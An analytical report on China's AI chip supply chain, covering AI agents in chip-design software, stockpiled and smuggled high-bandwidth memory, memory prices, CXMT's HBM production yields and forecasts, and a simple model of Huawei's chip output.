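AI is already speeding up parts of chip design in China. Lenovo and Xpeedic, a Chinese vendor of simulation software, spent more than a year building a system of AI agents that plan work and run design tools. 王 reports that in a demonstration described in November 2026, the system made design iterations about five times as fast and cut manual operations by about 90%. These are the developers' own figures, and a demonstration is easier than a full chip project.

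Making one step five times as fast also speeds up the whole project by much less. If the step takes up 20% of the schedule, the project takes 16% less time.

Empyrean's 2025 AI products do narrower jobs. Aether Coder writes scripts that automate Empyrean's design platform. Another tool, for display panels rather than chips, separates real layout errors from false alarms. The company says it removes 98% of false alarms of the same type. In 2026 Empyrean moved closer to AI chips by pairing its formal verification tool with an AI agent called UCAgent, as 吴 (2026) reports in *WAIC 2026 的 “隐形主角*. Verification is a promising use of AI because it takes up most of the design effort and a formal tool can check the agent's work.

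None of these agents replaces the missing software. An agent can choose settings, start a placement run and react to the result, but it still needs a program that can place the gates. Huang Xiaobo of Xpeedic described a division of labour in which AI explores and physical simulation verifies. A Chinese designer who lost American placement software would have to run the agent with a weaker tool. The agent could make up for some of the tool's weakness by trying many more layouts, provided the designer had enough computing power.

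AI could do more by helping vendors write the tools themselves. Liu names faster research and development as one of Empyrean's four aims for AI, and in December 2026 the company announced a partnership with a leading Chinese developer of language models. Faster programming would help most with features that developers can test on a computer, and less with certification, which requires a foundry's confidential data and measurements from test chips that take months to make. AI could therefore shorten the time estimated above for designing the first chip more than the time for the foundry's preparation.

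Established vendors may benefit more from AI-assisted design because they have more data. CITIC Securities, a Chinese broker, considers engineering data the main competitive advantage in this field, according to 智通财经's *中信证券：EDA价值有望重估 建议关注相关国产公司* (2026). Synopsys and Cadence have worked with far more customers at the most advanced nodes, so they have more examples for training AI models. They are also adding AI agents to their tools. CITIC describes AI-assisted design as only now entering its validation phase, and Liu himself has warned that some of the excitement is hype.

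## How much foreign high-bandwidth memory still reaches China

Chinese companies bought about 13 million foreign HBM stacks before the American control took full effect at the end of 2024, and they had probably used most of them by late 2026. Some foreign stacks still arrive, attached to cheap processors that the buyers throw away, but nobody has published a reliable count. Prices in China suggest that these deliveries fall well short of demand. (These figures leave out the HBM inside finished Nvidia chips.)

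### The stockpile

According to AI Frontiers, Huawei and Baidu stockpiled 6 million Samsung stacks while the US government was signalling that controls were coming, and Chinese firms then bought another 7 million in the month between the rule's announcement and the deadline for full compliance.

The total of 13 million stacks comes from SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers the chip industry. In April 2025, *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384* (Patel, Nishball and Xie, 2025) reported that Huawei had stockpiled that many, with Samsung as the main supplier. That September, *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025) gave a breakdown in which Samsung directly supplied 11.4 million stacks, 7 million of them in the final month, and the rest came through other suppliers and routes.

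The "6 million from Samsung" therefore looks like a small mistake. SemiAnalysis estimates that about 4.4 million of those stacks came from Samsung and 1.6 million from elsewhere. The total is the same, but it rests on that firm's estimate alone, which AI Frontiers doesn't independently confirm. It's also unclear how much of the stockpile belongs to Huawei, because the April article assigns all 13 million stacks to Huawei, while the September one assigns them to China as a whole.

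Samsung had spare stacks because it had failed to win orders from Western AI chip designers, according to Patel and colleagues. It now competes with SK hynix for first place in the world market, so a new control would probably not prompt another sale of that size.

Most of the stockpile is probably HBM2E, the type used in Huawei's Ascend 910C. An HBM3E stack moves about three times as much data per second, so counting stacks understates the value of any newer memory that arrives now.

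### From stacks to chips

Each Ascend 910C uses eight stacks, so 13 million stacks are enough for 1.6 million chips. If 30% of packages fail and their memory is lost, the number falls to 1.1 million. The difference of almost 490,000 chips is about three-quarters of the 910C output that SemiAnalysis forecast for 2025. Each percentage point of packaging yield changes the total by about 16,000 chips.

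AI Frontiers estimates that the stockpile is enough for 1.6 million chips, which assumes that no packages fail, but it applies a 70% yield to chips that use Chinese-made HBM. The comparison is uneven because packages can fail whoever made the memory. On these figures, the stockpile is 2.7 times as large as AI Frontiers' estimate of Chinese HBM output in 2026. Applying the same yield to both lowers the ratio to 1.9.

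SemiAnalysis also leaves out packaging losses when it converts the stockpile into chips. It does the same with the 2.9 million logic dies that Huawei obtained from TSMC. It converts them into 800,000 Ascend 910Bs, which have one die each, and 1.05 million 910Cs, which have two, and those chips would use every die.

Confusing dies with stacks leads to a larger error. AI Frontiers estimates Chinese output at 7 million "dies", enough for about 600,000 AI chips, but the arithmetic works only if the 7 million are stacks. At eight dies to a stack, 7 million dies would be enough for about 77,000 chips.

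### How much is left

SemiAnalysis estimates that Huawei shipped 507,000 Ascend chips in 2024, most of them 910Bs. It forecast 805,000 for 2025, of which 653,000 would be 910Cs. Cottier and Bye cite a later estimate that Huawei had sold 907,000 units of the 910C by March 2026.

The table below uses these figures to estimate how many stacks Huawei has used. It assumes that a 910B takes four stacks, since it has half as many logic dies as a 910C, and it counts all the 2024 chips as 910Bs.

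| Up to | Chips | Packaging yield | Stacks used | Left of 13 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2025 | 653,000 910Cs, 659,000 910Bs | 100% | 7.9 million | 5.1 million |
| End of 2025 | 653,000 910Cs, 659,000 910Bs | 70% | 11.2 million | 1.8 million |
| March 2026 | 907,000 910Cs, 659,000 910Bs | 100% | 9.9 million | 3.1 million |
| March 2026 | 907,000 910Cs, 659,000 910Bs | 70% | 14.1 million | None (1.1 million short) |

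The real remainder is smaller, because Baidu and other companies also used some of the stacks. SemiAnalysis expected China to run out of foreign HBM by the end of 2025. That forecast is hard to reconcile with its own assumption of no losses, which would have left Huawei with about 5 million stacks. The forecast makes much more sense if many packages failed or other companies used a lot of memory.

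The last row shows that the estimates conflict, since Huawei can't have used more stacks than it had. Either its packaging yield was above 76%, or more HBM arrived after the control took effect, or one of the estimates is wrong. Huawei was still selling the 910C in September 2026, so little of the stockpile is likely to remain.

### Memory removed from finished packages

Some suppliers exploit the loophole for HBM packaged with a weak processor. Once the package is in China, a workshop removes the memory and discards the processor.

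In April 2025, Patel and colleagues described one such operation. They reported that CoAsia Electronics, Samsung's HBM distributor in Greater China, supplied HBM2E to a chip design company called Faraday, which had it packaged with a cheap logic die and shipped to China. They considered the shipments technically legal. Their evidence included a surge in CoAsia's revenue just after the control began.

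By September SemiAnalysis believed that this trade had stopped, because revenue had returned to normal, though it warned of other possible sources. AI Frontiers repeated the judgement in February 2026 and said that others would probably try the same thing. The revenue figures indicate only that these companies had stopped, and can't rule out a similar trade through companies that nobody was watching.

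Reports in November 2026 suggest that the practice had continued or restarted. The Information's *How Smugglers Get Expensive Memory Chips to China from South Korea* reports that the technique has begun to catch on among smugglers. According to a summary in *HBM smuggling* (Stan, 2026), packaging firms in Taiwan, South Korea and Southeast Asia attach Samsung and SK hynix memory to processors too weak to be useful in data centres. The packages go to Hong Kong, where couriers pick them up and carry them into mainland China, and many stacks crack or warp along the way.

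The report relies on people familiar with Huawei's supply chain, including smugglers and Huawei customers. TechRadar, which Stan quotes, noted that the report gives no shipment volumes, seizures, company names or failure rates. Samsung and SK hynix told The Information that they comply with the export rules, and SK hynix said it had not supplied Huawei since 2020. Both statements could be true even if the report is right, because the memory passes through other companies first.

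Supplying 100,000 AI chips this way, with eight stacks each, would take about 1.5 million smuggled stacks if a quarter of the stacks broke during removal and 30% of the new packages failed. The breakage rate is only an illustration, but any realistic losses mean that smuggled stacks yield fewer chips than the same number bought openly.

Huawei may be counting on this supply. The Information reported that Huawei had told some customers that its next flagship chip, the Ascend 960DT, would mostly use Samsung and SK hynix memory, and had asked some of them to find the memory themselves. Huawei's customers are also the main buyers of smuggled stacks, according to *삼성·SK HBM, 중국서 4000달러에 거래"…미국 수출통제 뚫은 밀수 시장* (한, 2026). If Huawei is counting on this supply, it doubts that Chinese memory makers can produce enough HBM for its main product of 2027.

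Taking a 960DT apart would be a better test than interviewing dealers. When the US government, TechInsights and others obtained Ascend 910Bs and 910Cs, they found TSMC logic dies in every one. A similar examination could show who made a 960DT's memory, though not how it reached China. The findings could also cause trouble for the Korean companies. In 2024 the United States investigated TSMC after its dies turned up in a Huawei product, then ordered it to stop supplying AI chips to China.

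### What Chinese buyers pay

A broker in Shenzhen told The Information that a single HBM3E stack now costs about $4,000 in China, up from several hundred dollars a year earlier. The six to eight stacks in a typical AI chip would cost about $24,000–32,000 at that price.

Finished chips have also become more expensive. Reuters' *Exclusive-China's AI chipmakers raise prices as high-bandwidth memory shortage bites* (2026) gave these figures, which come from people familiar with the companies' pricing:

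| Product | Earlier price | Price in September 2026 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei Ascend 950DT card | About 167,000–208,000 yuan in July (calculated from the increase) | Over 250,000 yuan | 20–50% |
| Huawei Ascend 950PR card | About 60,000 yuan in January | Over 80,000 yuan | About a third |
| Huawei Ascend 910C board | About 90,000 yuan in January | Over 110,000 yuan | Over 22% |
| Cambricon 690 | Not given | Not given | 20–30% in two months |

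Two smaller chip designers, MetaX and Iluvatar CoreX, raised their prices by similar amounts. Cambricon told a Chinese newspaper that it had not announced any price rise, according to 观察者网's *华为、寒武纪等被曝对AI芯片涨价，部分产品两个月内涨幅达到20%至50%* (2026). This doesn't quite deny the Reuters report, which described prices quoted privately.

Huawei's 950DT now costs about $37,000, almost double the $20,000 that Epoch AI assumed. If Nvidia's B300 still costs $40,000, it offers about 6.3 times as much 4-bit computing per dollar as the 950DT, up from 3.4 times at the assumed price. The comparison is rough because Huawei's price covers a whole card.

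The price increases are too small for most Chinese AI chips to contain memory bought at $4,000 a stack. The price of a 910C board rose by about 20,000 yuan ($3,000), or around $370 for each of its eight stacks. Cambricon also said that its gross margin (the share of revenue left after production costs) remained high and stable, according to *寒武纪前三季度营收净利润双双翻倍，营收95亿元、存货116亿元* (郑, 2026). Chipmakers are probably still using older inventory, cheaper types of memory or stacks bought on better terms. The $4,000 price indicates what a desperate buyer pays for one more stack, so it is a poor estimate of the average price.

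China's requests in trade talks are further evidence that the control has an effect. According to SemiAnalysis, Beijing asked Washington in 2025 to relax the limits on HBM, but did not ask for more access to TSMC or lithography machines.

### Cambricon's results

Cambricon's sales in the third quarter of 2026 fell short of expectations as chip supply tightened, according to *CXMT to start AI memory production* (Popa, 2026). The shortage may have limited the company's growth, but revenue still rose 104% from a year earlier to a record 3.53 billion yuan (Yicai Global, *Cambricon Announces Record Third-Quarter Results Amid AI Boom*, 2026).

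Cambricon's growth had already slowed, from about 160% in the first quarter to 76% in the second. China Economic Review's *Chinese chipmaker Cabricon sees slowing of growth* (2026) attributes this to supply constraints and stronger competition in China. Competitors found enough memory to grow. In the third quarter, revenue rose 367% at MetaX and more than eighteenfold at Moore Threads, another AI chip designer, according to IT之家. Both started from a much lower base than Cambricon.

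Cambricon's inventories are harder to interpret. They grew from 4.9 billion yuan at the end of 2025 to 11.7 billion in September 2026, according to *明年芯片出货超100万颗？* (可, 2026). This could reflect a memory shortage, since a company that lacks HBM can accumulate logic dies it cannot package, but it could equally reflect buying ahead for future orders. The company also wrote off 502 million yuan, mainly because raw materials it had stockpiled earlier were getting old. Some of what Chinese firms bought in advance may therefore be unsuitable for their newest chips.

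Cambricon's plans don't suggest that it expects a lasting shortage. It aims for a total of at least 100 billion yuan in revenue from 2026 to 2028. If it meets its 2026 target of 13.5 billion, it will have to average about 43 billion a year in 2027 and 2028, more than three times as much.

### The worldwide shortage and other explanations

Memory is scarce everywhere, so not all of these price increases are due to export controls. China Daily's *Phone prices jump amid AI chip supply squeeze* (2026) reports that memory costs have risen five- to sevenfold since early 2025 as manufacturers shift production to memory for AI servers. *Several Chinese chipmakers post upbeat Q3 earnings* (Zhang, 2026) reports that CXMT's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was seven times that of a year earlier, partly because the DRAM shortage had raised prices. Micron expects supply to remain tight beyond 2027.

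If "several hundred dollars" means about $500, the price of smuggled HBM3E rose eightfold in a year. The price of ordinary memory rose almost as much over a somewhat longer period, even though its sale was not under a comparable control. The rise in the smuggled price is therefore weak evidence that the control works.

The difference between Chinese and foreign prices is much better evidence than Chinese prices alone, because a worldwide shortage raises prices for everyone. Reuters reports that HBM from unofficial channels in China typically costs several times what buyers elsewhere pay. If it costs four times as much, for example, a stack that sells for $4,000 in China would cost about $1,000 abroad, and the other $3,000 would reflect the control and the cost and risk of evading it. But part of that gap may exist because smugglers' customers buy a few stacks at a time, while large foreign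 buyers often have long-term contracts. In a shortage, people who buy in small quantities without such contracts pay more in any country.

The price of Huawei's 950PR rose by about a third, more than that of the 910C, which uses Korean HBM. Epoch AI suspects that the 950PR doesn't use HBM at all. If so, controls on HBM can't directly explain the increase, but higher prices for all kinds of memory or strong demand for AI chips could. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, is buying 100,000 chips from Iluvatar this year, twice as many as first planned, and Iluvatar has diverted chips meant for its own use to help fill the order.

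In 2024 Samsung had surplus HBM and would have sold more of it to China if it could. In 2026, because of the worldwide shortage, Chinese firms would have to outbid Nvidia and other customers for stacks even without the control. Lifting the control would bring prices in China closer to world prices, but Chinese firms would probably gain fewer stacks than they would have in 2024.

Factory capacity for logic dies could be a tighter limit than memory. Zhang Mingxing, a computer scientist at Tsinghua University who co-founded an AI company, told Chinese media that domestic AI chips sell as fast as factories can make them, and that supply would not ease until new production lines open in 2028 or 2029. In 2025, however, SemiAnalysis expected SMIC to make more Ascend dies than Huawei had memory for. Both could be right about different companies, since Huawei and Cambricon compete for SMIC's capacity.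 If logic dies become the main limit, Chinese buyers will have less reason to pay extra for HBM, and its price in China should move closer to the world price even if the export control remains.

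## How quickly Chinese firms can make their own high-bandwidth memory

CXMT expects to begin limited production of HBM3E by the end of 2026, but only 20–30% of its output works, compared with about 70% at SK hynix. At these yields, CXMT's annual output won't approach the 13 million foreign stacks that Chinese firms stockpiled until about 2028. The two hardest steps are making good DRAM dies and stacking them without damage.

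### Making a stack

A memory maker first produces DRAM dies on a wafer and makes vertical connections through them. It then thins the dies, stacks them on a base die and tests the stack. Zakaria found in the ChinaTalk article *How Far Can Chinese HBM Go?* that Chinese firms sell machines for many of these steps. The control status of most stacking tools below comes from Epoch AI.

| Step | Machines | Main foreign sellers | Chinese makers | US control |
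|---|---|---|---|---|
| DRAM die | Lithography | ASML | No match for the most advanced machines | Most advanced types |
| DRAM die | Etching and deposition | Applied Materials, Lam Research, Tokyo Electron | AMEC, Naura | Advanced types |
| Vertical connections | Deep etching, copper filling | Applied Materials, Lam Research, Tokyo Electron | AMEC and Naura, for etching | Yes, except Tokyo Electron's etching machines |
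| Thinning and cutting | Grinders, polishers, dicing machines | DISCO, Tokyo Seimitsu | Hwatsing, for polishing | Few |
| Bonding with solder | Bonders that use heat and pressure | Hanmi | U-Precision, for HBM packaging | Accounts differ |
| Hybrid bonding | Bonders that join copper directly | Besi, EV Group, Applied Materials | Naura, Maxwell | No |
| Inspection | Tools that check alignment and find defects | KLA, Onto Innovation, Camtek | Little public evidence | No |

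A chipmaking tool that is on sale may not be ready for a production line. In January 2026, Tom's Hardware's *Chinese semiconductor industry gears up for domestic HBM3 production* reported that it was unclear whether CXMT and others had qualified the new Chinese tools for mass production.

Memory makers name their recent DRAM processes 1x, 1y, 1z, 1α, 1β and 1γ, from oldest to newest. CXMT's main process, G4, is roughly equivalent to 1z, which Zakaria considers good enough for HBM3. TechInsights' *China Enters 2025 with Big Memory Breakthroughs* confirmed that memory modules on sale contained G4 dies. But HBM dies are larger than ordinary DRAM dies and have to perform better, so more of them fail.

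CXMT can probably improve its process by two more generations without the most advanced lithography. Micron reached 1β with older deep ultraviolet machines by printing some layers in several exposures. At 1γ, Micron used an extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machine for one layer, and export controls keep those machines out of China. Zakaria therefore expects DRAM dies to become a serious obstacle at HBM4E, the generation after HBM4.

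Etching and deposition are less of a barrier. The holes that store charge in a DRAM die can be 40 to 60 times as deep as they are wide, and the Chinese firms AMEC and Naura sell machines that make them. But Chinese suppliers meet only about 15% of the country's demand for advanced etching tools and 5–10% of its demand for deposition tools, so CXMT depends heavily on foreign machines.

The vertical connections need holes 3–5 micrometres wide and up to 100 micrometres deep. AMEC advertises a machine that can make holes as narrow as 1 micrometre and several hundred micrometres deep. Zakaria doesn't expect this step to hold CXMT back, although advertised specifications don't show how fast a machine works or how many wafers it spoils.

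Thinning makes HBM dies prone to warping and cracking. An HBM die is about one twenty-fifth as thick as a conventional DRAM die, according to Applied Materials' *Tackling Key HBM and Advanced Packaging Bottlenecks for the AI Era*.

Memory makers commonly bond the dies in one of two ways. Samsung and Micron press them together one at a time, with a film between them. SK hynix heats the whole stack at once and fills the gaps with a moulding compound. This method is faster and carries heat away better, but it makes warping harder to control. CXMT has reportedly chosen SK hynix's method. SK hynix has an exclusive deal with the Japanese company that makes its compound, so CXMT needs another supplier and may take years to perfect the process.

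Zakaria says export controls don't cover bonding machines for HBM, while Patel and colleagues describe Hanmi's machines for HBM3 as restricted. The disagreement may not matter much, because Patel and colleagues think older machines can do the bonding more slowly at little extra cost.

The base die carries data in and out of the stack and limits the stack's bandwidth. Memory makers can produce it on a DRAM process for generations up to HBM3E. For HBM4, SK hynix and Samsung switched to logic processes and reached at least 10 billion bits per second on each data line, while Micron kept a DRAM process and reached about 9 billion. CXMT could use a DRAM process, as Micron did, or a 12 nm logic process. Zakaria estimates that a DRAM base die would reduce the bandwidth of CXMT's memory by about 10%.

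### How losses multiply

Makers test DRAM dies before stacking them because one bad die can ruin a stack. If only 30% of dies work and a factory stacked eight untested ones, all eight would work in about one stack in 15,000. Testing removes most of the bad dies first, so the calculation becomes:

overall yield = share of dies that work × share of stacks that survive assembly

If 30% of dies work and 70% of stacks survive, the overall yield is 21%. Small differences in the reliability of each bonding step have a large effect on the second number:

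| Success rate per layer | 8 layers | 12 layers | 16 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 92% | 89% | 85% |
| 95% | 66% | 54% | 44% |

*China’s CXMT Is Set to Challenge DRAM Incumbents* (Wang, Xie and Patel, 2026) assumes that, for CXMT's eight-layer HBM3, 35% of dies work and 70% of stacks survive, for an overall yield of about 25%. The 70% figure implies a success rate of 95.6% per layer. At that rate, 59% of 12-layer stacks would survive, and the overall yield would fall to about 20%.

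Popa (2026), in *China’s CXMT will make AI memory despite yields as low as 20%*, attributes the 20–30% yield for HBM3E to two people who spoke to Reuters. The figure is close to the earlier estimate for HBM3, but it isn't clear whether it refers to dies or finished stacks. If it refers to dies and 70% of stacks survive assembly, 14–21% of the potential output would become working stacks.

These yields determine how many stacks a wafer produces. A standard 300 mm wafer holds about 520 dies of 121 mm², roughly the size of an HBM3E die. If 35% of the dies work, they can make about 23 eight-layer stacks, of which 16 survive assembly. With an overall yield of 70%, the same wafer would produce about 46 stacks.

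### CXMT's record

CXMT began in 2016 with technology from Qimonda, a bankrupt German memory maker. It obtained Qimonda's technical documents, licensed the company's former patents and hired engineers from abroad. The city of Hefei and other state investors funded it through almost a decade of losses.

CXMT's first HBM samples appeared in 2024. TechNode's *Chinese firms CXMT and Wuhan Xinxin make progress in high bandwidth memory* (2024) reported in May that CXMT had developed them with the packaging firm Tongfu Microelectronics and shown them to customers.

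CXMT is unlikely to have been producing HBM2 on a large scale in August 2024, when Tom's Hardware's *China's CXMT begins mass-producing HBM2 memory well ahead of schedule* relayed a DIGITIMES report that mass production had begun two years early. TrendForce later reported that customers were still receiving HBM2 samples and that CXMT expected to start low-volume production by mid-2025. It also reported that CXMT had only begun to acquire its HBM2 equipment in the third quarter of 2024.

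CXMT's HBM3 has taken longer than planned. The company sent samples to Huawei in 2025, according to Wccftech's *China CXMT ships out pivotal HBM3 samples to Huawei*. In January 2026, its HBM3 was still in early verification, according to TrendForce's *HBM Market Bulletin* (2026). CXMT then delayed the project to the second half of the year, Mujtaba reported in *China’s Premiere Memory Maker Hits HBM3 Roadblock*. In June, Wang and colleagues reported that the company was still struggling to supply eight-layer HBM3 reliably and might skip to HBM3E.

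CXMT was making small quantities of HBM3E by the end of August 2026, Yim reported for Reuters, citing The Information. Cambricon and T-Head, Alibaba's chip designer, were testing it. Tom's Hardware's *CXMT reportedly begins risk production of HBM3E memory* called this "risk production", meaning trial manufacture before the product is fully proven.

In October, Popa reported that CXMT expected to begin limited production within two months. The company had sent customers two versions, one of them revised to improve yields. In tests, its HBM3E performed closer to SK hynix's HBM3 than to SK hynix's HBM3E, so anyone judging the product by its name would overestimate its performance.

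### How many stacks China can make

AI Frontiers' estimate of 7 million stacks in 2026, which the commentary calls dies, is much higher than other estimates.

| Source | Chinese HBM output in 2026 | AI chips it could supply |
|---|---|---|
| Patel and colleagues, September 2025 | 2 million stacks from CXMT | 250,000–300,000 Ascend 910Cs |
| AI Frontiers, February 2026 | 7 million stacks | 600,000 |
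| Epoch AI, 2026 | About 1 million stacks for Huawei, before packaging losses | 240,000 Ascend 950DTs |

The chip counts aren't directly comparable, because a 910C uses eight stacks and a 950DT uses four. Epoch AI's figure counts only Huawei's share of the memory, while the 7 million covers all Chinese makers and all buyers.

The estimate of 2 million stacks is close to what CXMT's wafer numbers imply. Wang and colleagues estimate that CXMT was using about 5,000 wafers a month for HBM at the end of 2025 and expect it to use nearly 30,000 a month at the end of 2026. Epoch AI assumes that turning a new wafer into memory in a finished AI chip takes five months. If CXMT increases its HBM production steadily, about 115,000 wafers could supply chips finished in 2026. At 16 stacks per wafer, that comes to 1.8 million stacks.

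At SK hynix's yield, the same wafers would produce about 5.3 million stacks. To reach 7 million, CXMT would need both better yields and more wafers, unless smaller Chinese makers supplied the difference. AI Frontiers calls its estimate highly uncertain.

Actual output may be lower than any of these estimates. *The state of China's memory industry in 2026* (Downing, 2026) reported in late November that no Chinese company was yet making HBM in volume.

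Output could grow quickly after that. Wang and colleagues expect CXMT to use 55,000 wafers a month for HBM by the end of 2027 and 100,000 by the end of 2028. With the same yields and five-month delay, it would make about 6.4 million stacks in 2027 and 12 million in 2028. If it doubled its yield, it could pass 12 million in 2027. AI Frontiers' figure of 7 million stacks is therefore plausible for 2027.

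### Samples, volume and cost

A working sample shows that a company can make a few good stacks, perhaps after discarding many bad ones. Volume production requires steady yields, enough machines and customers who have tested the memory in their own chips. CXMT's low-volume production of HBM2 was due about a year after its first samples. Its HBM3 still had problems in mid-2026, although Huawei had received samples in 2025.

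CXMT will take even longer to match its competitors' costs. If 25% of CXMT's potential output works, compared with 70% at SK hynix, CXMT needs 2.8 times as many wafers for each working stack. Wang and colleagues estimate that even CXMT's ordinary DDR5 memory costs over 30% more per bit than its rivals'. According to *中CXMT D램 기술 진전···HBM은 삼성·SK와 격차* (고, 2026), CXMT plans to make limited quantities of HBM3E for Chinese AI chip companies, so it doesn't yet have to compete on price with Korean makers globally.

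CXMT also has to give up profitable sales to make HBM. The memory shortage raised its operating margin to about 70% in the first quarter of 2026, and almost all of that profit came from ordinary DRAM. A wafer of ordinary DRAM yields more than three times as many bits as one used for CXMT's HBM. In the prospectus for its stock market listing, CXMT sets aside 29.5 billion yuan for new production technology and research but doesn't mention an HBM project.

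Wang and colleagues conclude that ordinary DRAM makes more commercial sense for now, but that depends on what CXMT can charge for HBM. CXMT's revenue in the first quarter was about $7.3 billion from roughly 800,000 wafers, or about $9,000 per wafer. At 16 stacks per wafer, it would need to charge about $560 a stack, plus the extra cost of stacking, to do as well with HBM. Large customers would pay much less than the $4,000 that a smuggled HBM3E stack costs in China, but HBM could still be worthwhile at a fraction of that price.

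How much HBM China produces may also depend on the government. In their forecasts for 2027 and 2028, Wang and colleagues assume that Beijing will push CXMT to make more HBM. If CXMT resists, output will be lower than they forecast, whatever its technical progress.

### How past forecasts turned out

Estimates of China's lag in HBM range from two to ten years. *Chinese chipmakers gear up to produce HBM for AI chips* (Tom's Hardware, May 2024) put it at a decade. Three months later, after the reports about HBM2, The Asia Business Daily wrote that the gap with Korea might narrow to two or three years.

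In spring 2025, Wang's *Mapping China's HBM Advances* lowered a December 2024 estimate of six to eight years to three to four years. CXMT hadn't released a new generation of HBM between the two estimates. The estimate changed mainly because of reports that the company planned to mass-produce HBM3 in 2026 and HBM3E in 2027.

Forecasts of particular products are easier to check. Wang cites a January 2024 SemiAnalysis forecast that CXMT's HBM3E could begin shipping by mid-2025. Chen's *CXMT said to target 2026 HBM3E mass production* gives another, from September 2025.

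| Forecast | Made in | What had happened by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| HBM3E ships by mid-2025 (SemiAnalysis) | January 2024 | Small quantities by August 2026, about a year late |
| HBM3 enters mass production in the first half of 2026 (Wang) | Spring 2025 | CXMT missed the date |
| HBM3E may enter mass production in 2026 (Chen) | September 2025 | CXMT planned only limited production by the end of the year |
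| CXMT completes development of HBM3E in 2027 (DIGITIMES) | October 2025 | Customers had samples in 2026 |
| HBM3 yield stays below 40% until late 2026 (experts cited by Zakaria) | Late 2025 | Consistent with the estimate of about 25% in June |

CXMT has sometimes produced samples earlier than expected, but it has tended to reach volume production late. It plans to expand HBM3E production in 2027. If that plan slips by a year, as earlier ones did, large volumes won't arrive until 2028.

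CXMT's current lag depends on the measure used. It began making small quantities of HBM3E about two years after the leading makers started supplying it in 2024. But CXMT's product performs more like HBM3, which Nvidia's H100 used in 2022, so the performance gap is about four years. CXMT has not yet closed the gap in volume production.

### Huawei's unnamed supplier and YMTC

Huawei hasn't said who makes the own-brand memory in its Ascend 950 chips. CXMT is the most likely supplier because it has far more DRAM capacity than any other Chinese company.

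But CXMT's HBM3E samples don't seem fast enough for the 950DT. Huawei specifies 4 TB per second from four stacks, so each must deliver 1 TB per second. A standard HBM3 stack delivers 819 GB per second, so four would provide only about 3.3 TB per second. Wang and colleagues expect Huawei and CXMT to make up the difference with a custom design that doesn't follow the industry's standard interface. Huawei could also be using smuggled Korean memory in some of its chips.

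The memory capacity of the Huawei chips on sale could help show how far Huawei's memory supplier has progressed. Epoch AI infers that the 144 GB version of the 950DT has 12-layer stacks and the 96 GB version has eight-layer ones. It assumes Huawei is shipping the 96 GB version in 2026 because CXMT is more likely to be able to make eight-layer stacks. If the 144 GB version became widely available with Chinese memory, that would be good evidence of progress in stacking.

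Another possible supplier is Wuhan Xinxin (XMC). In early 2024 it began building a plant for 3,000 HBM wafers a month, according to TechNode. At CXMT's estimated yields, the plant could make about 580,000 stacks a year, enough for 144,000 Ascend 950DTs before packaging losses. That July, Huawei and Wuhan Xinxin denied working together on HBM, according to the South China Morning Post's *Huawei, chip maker Wuhan Xinxin develop high bandwidth memory chips*. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei gets all of Wuhan Xinxin's HBM, but no public evidence confirms this.

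YMTC, which has the same parent company as Wuhan Xinxin, said in 2024 that it couldn't mass-produce HBM, according to TimesLIVE's *Chinese firms make headway in producing high bandwidth memory for AI chipsets* (2024). It has since prepared to make DRAM and explored a partnership with CXMT, according to Tom's Hardware's *YMTC and CXMT team up to accelerate Chinese domestic HBM production*, which cites DIGITIMES. YMTC uses hybrid bonding in its flash memory, so it could help CXMT with later generations of HBM. But YMTC is on the Entity List, which makes it harder for the company to buy American equipment.

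Smaller companies are further behind. JHICC, another Chinese DRAM maker, was in the early stages of verifying HBM2 in January 2026, according to TrendForce. Its product would be two generations older than the memory Huawei needs for the 950DT.

### Designs that avoid standard HBM

Huawei has already reduced its need for HBM by using slower memory in the 950PR, its chip for processing prompts.

CXMT is also working on DRAM that designers can stack directly above or below a logic die. Standard HBM exchanges data through the edge of the logic die, where space for wiring is limited. Stacking the two would allow connections across the whole face of the die, so even slower DRAM could deliver a lot of data. *China's CXMT Is Betting On Customized DRAM To Circumvent U.S. Sanctions* (Sohail, 2026) reports that Chinese firms have made several sample chips of this kind and are working on projects for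 customers.

Samsung and SK hynix are more cautious because their standard products are so profitable. CXMT has less to lose, but nobody has shown that the new designs can match HBM at running AI models, or how much they would cost to mass-produce. Heat is also a problem because the memory sits directly against a processor that may use hundreds of watts.

Zakaria lists other possibilities, including a fast form of flash memory and chips that do calculations inside the memory. None is close to widespread use, so they shouldn't count towards Chinese supply in the next few years.

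### How long the stockpiled machines will last

CXMT expected the United States to put it on the Entity List in 2024 and bought years' worth of equipment in advance. Wang estimated that it had enough for DRAM and HBM production through 2026 or 2027. AI Frontiers gives the same dates and attributes them to "one analysis", so the two may well be the same estimate.

CXMT can keep producing after the stockpile runs out, because machines can last for many years, but it will have trouble adding production lines and replacing worn parts. American suppliers have already told their maintenance staff to leave CXMT, so breakdowns may become a problem before the company runs out of new machines.

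Wang and colleagues expect CXMT's total capacity to grow from about 265,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 500,000 at the end of 2028. That would be difficult if its supply of machines ended in 2027, so their forecast implies that CXMT will keep buying foreign equipment or find Chinese replacements. Patel and colleagues report that in 2025 CXMT could still buy leading machines for vertical connections from Japanese suppliers.

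China's own policy may also slow CXMT down. TrendForce cites requirements to use domestic suppliers as one reason for delays in mass production. These rules give Chinese toolmakers customers and experience, but at first they can leave CXMT with less reliable machines.

CXMT doesn't need hybrid bonding for the HBM it is trying to make now. HBM3E stacks have eight or 12 layers, which makers can join with solder. Stacks with more layers have less room for solder bumps because the package has a maximum height, so hybrid bonding will probably become necessary between 16 and 20 layers. CXMT is unlikely to make such stacks in volume before about 2029. Chinese firms will need hybrid bonding sooner if they stack memory directly on logic dies.

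Chinese HBM makers may already be preparing to use hybrid bonding. China's share of sales at Besi, the leading maker of hybrid bonding machines for individual dies, rose from about 27% in the first half of 2025 to 45% in the fourth quarter. Some of the machines sold to China may be for products other than HBM. Naura unveiled its own hybrid bonder in March 2026, so it has several years to improve the machine before Chinese HBM makers are likely to depend on it.

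## How much each control would change the number and quality of Chinese AI chips

Under the present rules, Huawei can probably make between 370,000 and 1.3 million AI chips with HBM in 2027, and the supply of memory will usually limit the number. Ending the supply of smuggled memory would cut that output by a little over a fifth. A full cut-off of American design software would hardly change 2027 output, because Huawei has already designed most of the chips it will sell that year. The cut-off would delay new chips in later years.

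### A simple model of output

A finished AI chip needs logic dies, memory stacks and a place on a packaging line. Whichever runs out first sets the limit:

finished chips = smallest of (logic dies ÷ dies per chip, HBM stacks ÷ stacks per chip, packaging capacity) × packaging yield

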